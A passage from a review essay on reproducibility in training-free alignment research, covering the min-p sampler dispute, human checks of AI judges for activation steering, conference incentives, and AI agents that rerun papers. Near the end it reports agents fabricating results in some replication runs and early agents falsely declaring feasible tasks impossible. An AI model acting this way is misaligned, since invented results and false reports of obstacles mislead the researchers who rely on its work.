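Nguyen and colleagues had also reported better benchmark scores with min-p. As with merging, the more settings researchers try, the higher the best score tends to be by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the samplers on GSM8K with equal numbers of settings. They used nine models in base and instruction-tuned versions, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and three random seeds. Top-k, top-p and min-p each had six cut-off values, which made 186 combinations of cut-off and temperature, while basic sampling had only the 31 temperatures.

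Schaeffer and colleagues drew *N* settings at random for each sampler, recorded the best score, and repeated this 150 times for every *N* from 1 to 100. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. Min-p's developers objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied that format from the developers' public notebook. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, although min-p now scored higher on two of 12 models.

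This is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best score a user can reach on GSM8K, but weaker evidence about high temperatures, where min-p is meant to help. All four samplers are equivalent to greedy decoding at temperature 0, and a draw of 100 settings from 186 will almost always include at least one of the six at that temperature, so every sampler's best score will be at least as good as greedy decoding's. Math scores also provide little evidence about creative writing, for which Nguyen and colleagues recommended min-p.

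A second version of the analysis is slightly unfair to min-p. It takes min-p's best score and subtracts the best score among all the other samplers. Together, the other samplers have up to three times as many tries, so min-p would tend to score lower even if all four were equally good. Comparing each sampler's own best score avoids this problem.

The original AI-judge results had the opposite bias. Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. They also compared each sampler with basic sampling at temperature 1 rather than with its rivals, even though judges can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

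They reported win rates of 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. According to results that the first author shared, each method had two available scores, and they reported the higher one for min-p (the other was 50.14%) and the lower one for top-p (the other was 50.43%). The gap is 1.94 points as reported, 1.58 between the two higher scores, and 0.07 between the two lower ones.

Nguyen and colleagues withdrew another claim after the critics questioned it. They had written that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, with a combined 1.1 million stars, the site's equivalent of likes. They had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also matches unrelated code. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. The replacement text cites the popularity of large software libraries that offer min-p as an option, but that popularity doesn't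 show how many of their users choose min-p.

### Do people and AI judges agree about steered text?

The min-p audit concerns people's opinions of the text itself. Most human studies of steering have the narrower purpose of checking the AI judge that produced the main results.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives a detailed example of human evaluation. Its new method, CCS, removes from a steering vector the directions along which other concepts vary more than the target concept does. Twenty-three people rated 296 answers to AxBench requests. The answers covered ten concepts and came from CCS, CAA, two other steering methods and the unsteered model. Raters didn't know which method had produced an answer, and none saw two answers to the same request.

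Raters gave AxBench's three marks on successive screens. They judged fluency from the answer alone, then saw the request and judged relevance, and learned the concept only at the end. They couldn't go back, so knowing the concept couldn't affect their fluency marks.

People and the AI judge ranked the five methods in the same order. Both gave CCS an average overall score of 1.01, while one gave the next best method 0.50 and the other gave it 0.66. They agreed much less on individual answers, where the rank correlation between human and AI scores was 0.55 for both the concept and relevance, and only 0.19 for fluency.

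These results are compatible because errors on individual answers largely cancel in an average. If marks for single answers were typically off by 0.7, an average over 59 answers would be off by about 0.09, far less than CCS's lead. But averaging reduces only random errors, not a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers. Such a bias could more easily explain a small gain like ExPO's than a lead as large as CCS's.

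The human marks were noisy too. Of the 296 answers, 202 had only one rater each. Where several people rated the same answer, they gave the same mark for the concept 54.8% of the time, so no judge could have matched all of them. The correlation for fluency was low partly because people gave 77% of the answers full marks, and a correlation is hard to detect when most marks are identical. The judge was stricter and gave 175 answers a 1, so it may exaggerate how much steering harms fluency, at least as ordinary readers see it.

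*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) compared several existing ways of making a model express emotions, including prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors. Five raters each saw 200 pairs of texts and chose which text in each pair expressed the emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. The best prompt, which included example texts, won most often for emotion, and a vector added at only two middle layers came second.

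The AI judge, GPT-4o, had ranked the methods similarly, but with larger margins than the human raters. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had recognised the intended emotion in 87.3% of the texts written with the best prompt and in about 75% of those written with the vector. The advantage of prompting over steering may therefore be smaller in practice than AI judges' scores indicate. The human study also supported the claim that vectors give more control over the strength of an emotion. When raters compared texts from different strengths of the same method, a stronger vector reliably made the emotion stronger, while wording such as "slightly" or "intensely" in a prompt was less reliable.

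The raters were the paper's own authors, so this is a weaker check than one with outside raters. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. However, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had no steering method to promote, and their finding that prompts work best agrees with AxBench's.

### Do people prefer the steered model?

A high score for CCS doesn't mean that people liked its answers. The researchers told raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the answer, because raters otherwise marked answers down for the out-of-place material that steering is designed to insert. This instruction makes sense for checking the judge, since AxBench rewards such material, but it means the ratings leave out how a user would react to the material.

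People rated CCS at least as high as the unsteered model for the concept on 97% of requests, but for fluency on only 67% and for relevance on only 59%, so they often found the steered answer less fluent or less relevant. CCS still had the higher overall AxBench score, which is 0 for any answer without the concept. The human study left out prompting, which had beaten CCS on AxBench.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, asked people about a more useful kind of steering. Their method, DIRECTER, makes a model attend more to the instructions in its prompt by enlarging the instruction tokens' keys, stored vectors that affect how much attention each token receives. For every new token, DIRECTER accepts the steered model's top choice only if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own top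 choice. Otherwise, it halves the number of steered layers and tries again.

The main test was IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as avoiding a certain word. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. Kang and Kim then checked whether the answers had become worse in other ways. Ten trained raters judged whether answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts completed the main task, and rated the writing from 1 to 5. They did not know which method had produced each answer. The table compares the raters' results with those of the AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. PASTA is an older method that also directs attention towards the instructions.

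| Method | Task completed, people | Task completed, AI judge | Writing, people | Writing, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84.0% | 84.8% | 4.36 | 4.39 |
| PASTA | 81.5% | 81.1% | 4.17 | 4.24 |
| DIRECTER | 85.9% | 91.7% | 4.36 | 4.40 |

DIRECTER improved task completion by 6.9 points according to the AI judge, but by 1.9 points according to human raters. People rated only 50 of the prompts, so 1.9 points amounts to less than one prompt, and Kang and Kim give no margin of error. Because the two sets of results cover different prompts, chance may explain part of the disagreement. The human ratings support the claim that DIRECTER does no obvious harm, but they don't establish that people find its answers better.

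The human ratings were not meant to test the main gain, because raters were told to ignore formatting rules such as writing in lower case, which software can check more reliably than people can. We don't know whether users would notice that a model follows about five more prompts in every hundred, or would choose it for that reason. A direct test would show people the full request and both answers, and ask which answer they prefer.

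### Comparing steered models with real people's behaviour

Records of what people do can be a stricter test than ratings. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used CAA to make language models imitate chatbot users. Developers test their systems with simulated users, which tend to be too polite and patient. For the contrasting texts, the researchers had a model reflect on the same conversations in both the user's role and the assistant's.

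An AI judge scored how much the steered messages resembled real users' messages, based on how short and informal they were and how gradually they gave information. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, which was better agreement than the judge in the CCS study had. Given pairs of real and synthetic messages, it preferred the synthetic one only 12% of the time. Applying the vector at the best layers raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score by about two points on a five-point scale, to above the score for a prompt that asked for user-like messages.

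Jeong and colleagues then tested whether the steered model would leave a conversation when a real user did. They used 735 real conversations in which the user had left after the eighth turn, and had the model decide after each turn whether to continue.

| Steering strength | Gave up at some point | Gave up at the right turn | Average distance from the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 4.4% | 4.14 turns |
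| 0.1 | 52.2% | 5.4% | 3.94 turns |
| 0.2 | 55.8% | 5.9% | 3.89 turns |
| 0.3 | 66.8% | 4.4% | 4.28 turns |

Steering made the model more likely to leave but hardly improved its timing. At the highest strength, the model often left much too early, and its timing was slightly worse than without steering. Yet the AI judge's score for user-like writing was highest at that strength. In simulated mathematics lessons, steering also brought the model's writing closer to that of real students, but it exaggerated the behaviour the model had been told to imitate, exceeding real students by an average of 17.9 percentage points.

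## What do these cases show about the field's standards of evidence?

Most results that changed on retesting changed for one of six reasons. The table gives the reason for each case and the easiest check that would have revealed the problem.

| Cause | Reported result | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring error | DoLa's gain on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Add a constant to the ordinary model's logits and score it with the same code |
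| Scoring error | Gemini truthfulness vector's gain on HaluEval | Compare a few labels with the answers by hand |
| Missing simple baseline | Visual contrastive decoding's gain on POPE | Run greedy decoding on the same questions |
| Missing simple baseline | Steering vectors' success at adding a concept | Ask for the concept in a prompt |
| Missing simple baseline | Merges that beat their parents' average | Compare with the better parent |
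| Missing simple baseline | ExPO's scores on mathematics | Score the early checkpoint before extrapolating |
| Unequal tuning | Min-p's higher win rate with an AI judge | Count the same number of settings for every sampler |
| Unequal tuning | Two-model contrast's loss to DoLa on GSM8K | Try one weaker contrast |
| Length-sensitive judge | ExPO's raw gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Report the length-controlled win rate (the ExPO paper did) |
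| Selection on the test benchmark | Top merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard | Score the winner on a benchmark nobody used to select it |
| Selection on the test benchmark | Gain from extrapolating a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B | Choose settings on half the questions and report the other half |
| Too few models or tasks | DoLa's usefulness for any language model | Run it on a model from another family |
| Too few models or tasks | URIAL's wins over official chat versions | Ask a follow-up question |

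Ten of these 13 checks need no new benchmark or model, and some need only a second look at existing scores. The DoLa paper gave its corrected score in an appendix, and the paper on visual contrastive decoding included a comparison between its method and greedy decoding in a supplement. A reviewer could have asked for either number in the main results without requiring a new experiment. The researchers disclosed this evidence but took their headline figures from the more flattering comparison.

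The table does not show that the early steering papers tended to report only average effects. Counting the answers that moved in the wrong direction would have taken a few lines of code.

### Is the rest of machine learning any better?

Similar problems have appeared in other parts of the field for years. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared variants of the generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images by trying to fool a second network. With enough tuning and random restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined methods that teach a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvements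 were marginal at best.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 audit of deep reinforcement learning, in which Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 prominent papers from the previous six years and concluded that many of the algorithms weren't the improvements their papers had claimed. By then, other researchers had spent years building on those algorithms.

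Language models that reason through mathematics problems are the most recent example. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), an audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues, found that many gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than reported under standardised evaluation. Small tests are part of the reason. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 9 points, larger than many of the improvements researchers want to measure.

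Unequal tuning, weak baselines and selection on the test set all appear in these older audits. Of the six causes in the table, only the length-sensitive judge is new. Training-free methods therefore don't look unusually unreliable, although the audits addressed different questions and don't provide comparable failure rates.

There is still reason to hold this research to a higher standard than reinforcement learning research, because merging two models or adding a vector takes little compute, whereas the audited reinforcement learning methods take a lot to run even once. But because training-free methods are easier to retest, a long list of failed retests may partly reflect how many people were able to run one.

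### What reviewers and conferences reward

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks to judge each paper. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, ten times the number it received less than a decade earlier. They know of only two incentives to review well. The best reviewers get free registration, and a rarely enforced rule lets a conference reject the papers of people who review badly.

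Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reforming peer review is impractical because finding and proving a deep flaw takes much longer than a few weeks. Their argument is less convincing for the cases in the table. A reviewer can ask for a greedy baseline without knowing why a gain is spurious, and a conference could ask for one in every paper. Enforcement would be harder. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, note that major conferences already have authors fill in reproducibility checklists but rarely check the answers.

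Errors that get through review are hard to correct. The largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a paper, and no standard way for other researchers to attach a correction. Critics mostly turn to blogs and social media, where nobody independent checks their criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new optimiser (an algorithm that adjusts weights during training) that seemed to beat a standard one because the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher who found the problem described it only on Twitter, saying the field wouldn't value a publication about it. Formal critiques can also go unnoticed. One published in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

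Some institutions have tried to make replication more rewarding. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) in 2018, inviting researchers to reproduce conference papers and report their results. University courses, including one in Amsterdam, adopted it. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers explain that such work gets little credit under the field's usual standard of novelty because it introduces no new architecture or record score. They therefore looked for better places to publish it, and in 2023 they moved from ReScience, a journal for reproducibility studies, to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a general machine learning journal.

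TMLR invites reproducibility studies and gives accepted ones a special certification. Schaeffer and colleagues report that one researcher still had to push back hard against reviewers there who didn't care about the work under criticism. The ECIR conference on information retrieval, the study of search systems, has a separate track for reproducibility papers. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* doesn't require the reproduction to succeed, and it excludes researchers who repeat their own experiments.

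### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Critiques would have to be rigorous and constructive, and address a paper's central claims rather than minor details. Reviewers would favour critiques that changed opinion about influential work. The conference would link each critique to the original paper, whose authors could take part in reviewing the critique.

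They rejected the name "Reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still lead to a misleading conclusion. This fits DoLa and visual contrastive decoding, since other teams closely reproduced the original scores for both.

Skeptics could object that critiques don't need a separate track, because conferences already accept strong ones, such as Agarwal and colleagues' award-winning audit of deep reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques have a harder time in review, because reviewers either don't care about the original paper or have ties to it. Their evidence for this is thin, since they acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and some of them wrote the critique in three of their five main examples of contested research. They know the difficulties first-hand, but they would also benefit from the new track.

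A track for refutations might also encourage petty or hostile submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on the reviewing criteria and a right of reply to prevent this. Both would help, but they would also take up reviewers' time, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say there are already too few reviewers.

Refutations can also be wrong. One critique claimed that a defence against images designed to fool a classifier didn't work, but its authors later found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion between reviewers and authors. A track with "Refutations" in its name also gives researchers little reason to submit a careful retest that confirms the original result, a problem their reply doesn't address. Without such retests, the published record would make the field look less reliable than it is.

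NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. It hasn't adopted the track under the proposed name, but in 2026 it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) an official track, the challenge's first at a major machine learning conference. Papers must first pass review at Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The track is open to confirmations, failed replications, and tests of whether a finding extends to new models or data, so it avoids the bias towards refutation.

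MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due for presentation in Sydney on December 10. One of them, the critique of min-p, won an Outstanding Paper Award, so a negative result can now bring some prestige. In two cases, a pair of papers tests the same original work, which gives readers a rare chance to compare replications. Judging by their titles, none of the 16 papers test model merging, weight extrapolation, steering or contrastive decoding.

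### Replication by AI agents

AI agents can now download a paper's code, repair it and run the experiments, so researchers can retest far more papers than before. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published results from trying this on the 168 papers selected for talks at the ICML conference, out of 23,918 submissions. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* that SAI completed reruns of 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims for 34 of them and more than 80% for only eight. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, so the share of papers above 80% is either 7.6% or 8.7%.

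Missing files and broken software lowered a paper's score just as a contradictory result did, so the scores don't show that more than nine in ten of the papers are wrong. The median share of a paper's claims that were reproduced was 28% to 30%, but it rose to 42% to 50% when SAI excluded experiments that hadn't run, had stopped early or needed too much hardware. Cost is another obstacle. SAI estimated that a complete rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper, and more than $100,000 for 17 of them.

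Hugging Face invited the public to test ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and some claims of falsification turned out to be wrong on review.

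The event rules in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* let participants choose their papers and offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Small-scale tests left many claims undecided, which is unsurprising given that budget.

To interpret these figures, we need to know how often agents fail on papers whose results are sound. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, provide some evidence. They gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed in advance one result to reproduce from each. The agents' success depended on what the original researchers had released:

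| Released material | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 15% |

The agents succeeded in 73 of the 400 attempts, and much of the fault for the failures was their own. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the agents' most common error was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

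For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 project in which Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. The papers and criteria differed, but the gap suggests that a skilled person would have succeeded on many papers where these agents failed. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and stronger or specially trained models may do better. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a fairly small model trained for replication outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on new replication tasks.

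The grading also introduces errors. In RECLAIM, a language model graded whether each attempt had succeeded, and three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's grades. The model's F1 score for successful reproductions was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of the model's successes that the people also accepted with the share of the people's successes that the model also identified.

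Agents can also invent results. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a study of research files designed for agents to read, reports in its appendix fabrication in three runs across 15 papers. Agents can be too cautious as well. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), which repeated calculations from computational physics, early agents often declared a task impossible when their software could do it. Two short reference files and a rule to consult them fixed this. The agents then came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 claims, counting only calculations that fitted the time available.

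Reading code for mistakes seems to produce fewer false alarms than rerunning it. Iversen and colleagues had an agent compare 100 papers with their code, with a second pass to try to disprove each problem it found. The agent reported 609 discrepancies across the 87 papers with code available. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones are included. These figures don't show how many problems the agent missed.

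Human approval may not filter out every bad complaint. A machine learning conference had agents audit 36 papers, and 20 issues remained open after people had approved the findings. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a second audit by a newer model, which recommended closing 15 of the 20. Either the papers' authors had fixed the problems or some of the original complaints were mistaken.

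Many of the problems in the table would not have shown up even in a perfect rerun. DoLa's inflated TruthfulQA score would pass under RECLAIM's standard, so an agent would also need to run the missing controls.

Economists have tried something closer to this. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the code for 4,452 articles, test how sensitive the results were to different choices, and extend the analysis where it could. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices and produced a suitable extension for 923. A discrepancy may be minor, so 78% isn't a failure rate. An agent that can vary the assumptions in an economics paper could presumably also add greedy decoding to the results table of an alignment paper.

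Agreement also depends on what counts as a match. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents rebuilt social-science analyses without the original code. Between 75% and 91% of their estimates had the right sign, depending on the agent, but reproducing whole tables or papers accurately was still difficult.

### Are the critiques a fair sample?

The table makes gains from training-free methods look spurious more often than they are, because researchers tend to retest results they already doubt. Suppose that 30 of 100 reported gains are spurious, and that critics retest 40% of the spurious ones but only 10% of the real ones. They would retest 12 spurious gains and 7 real ones, so 63% of the retested gains would fail even though only 30% of all the reported gains are spurious.

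The researchers who critiqued min-p clearly chose it as a target. They released the critique alongside their proposal for a refutations track, as an example of what such a track would publish, and a paper that held up would have served that purpose badly. This doesn't make their analysis wrong, and others can check it against the published data. But because of this selection, min-p's problems are weak evidence of how common such problems are.

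Some failed retests may also be the testers' fault, as when the DoLa paper ran two-model contrast at too high a strength. A null result is more credible when the testers first reproduce the original gain on the original model, as the DoLa retest did with Llama 7B.

Other findings, such as URIAL's wins over chat models and the Gemini vectors' lead over prompts, held at first but became outdated. Old tests can also make a method look worse than it is today. Most later tests of DoLa and visual contrastive decoding used models from 2023 and 2024, so they can't rule out a benefit on current models, though their results give little reason to expect one.

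Successful results are also more likely to be published. Researchers who propose a method have an incentive to report the models and settings on which it works, while a researcher who tries a steering vector, sees no effect and drops it leaves no record. Confirmations may go unpublished too, because reviewers value novelty. These biases partly offset one another, but nobody can tell by how much without a sample chosen before the results are known.

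Iversen and colleagues came close, drawing 100 papers at random from the empirical papers in NeurIPS 2025's main track. For only 8% of the papers, they found code that produced every result they traced. But they checked whether the code supported the papers' claims and didn't test the findings in new experiments. RECLAIM also began with a sample of 1,000 papers, but its creators then favoured the cheapest to run. SAI tried every paper given as a talk at ICML 2026, which avoids singling out doubtful papers but covers only the top 0.7% of submissions.

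None of these projects gives a replication rate for training-free alignment methods. A random sample of 50 papers would estimate the rate to within about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 200 to within about 7. Such a study is realistic because most of these methods take little enough compute to run. The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether success means reproducing the original gain or extending it to newer models.
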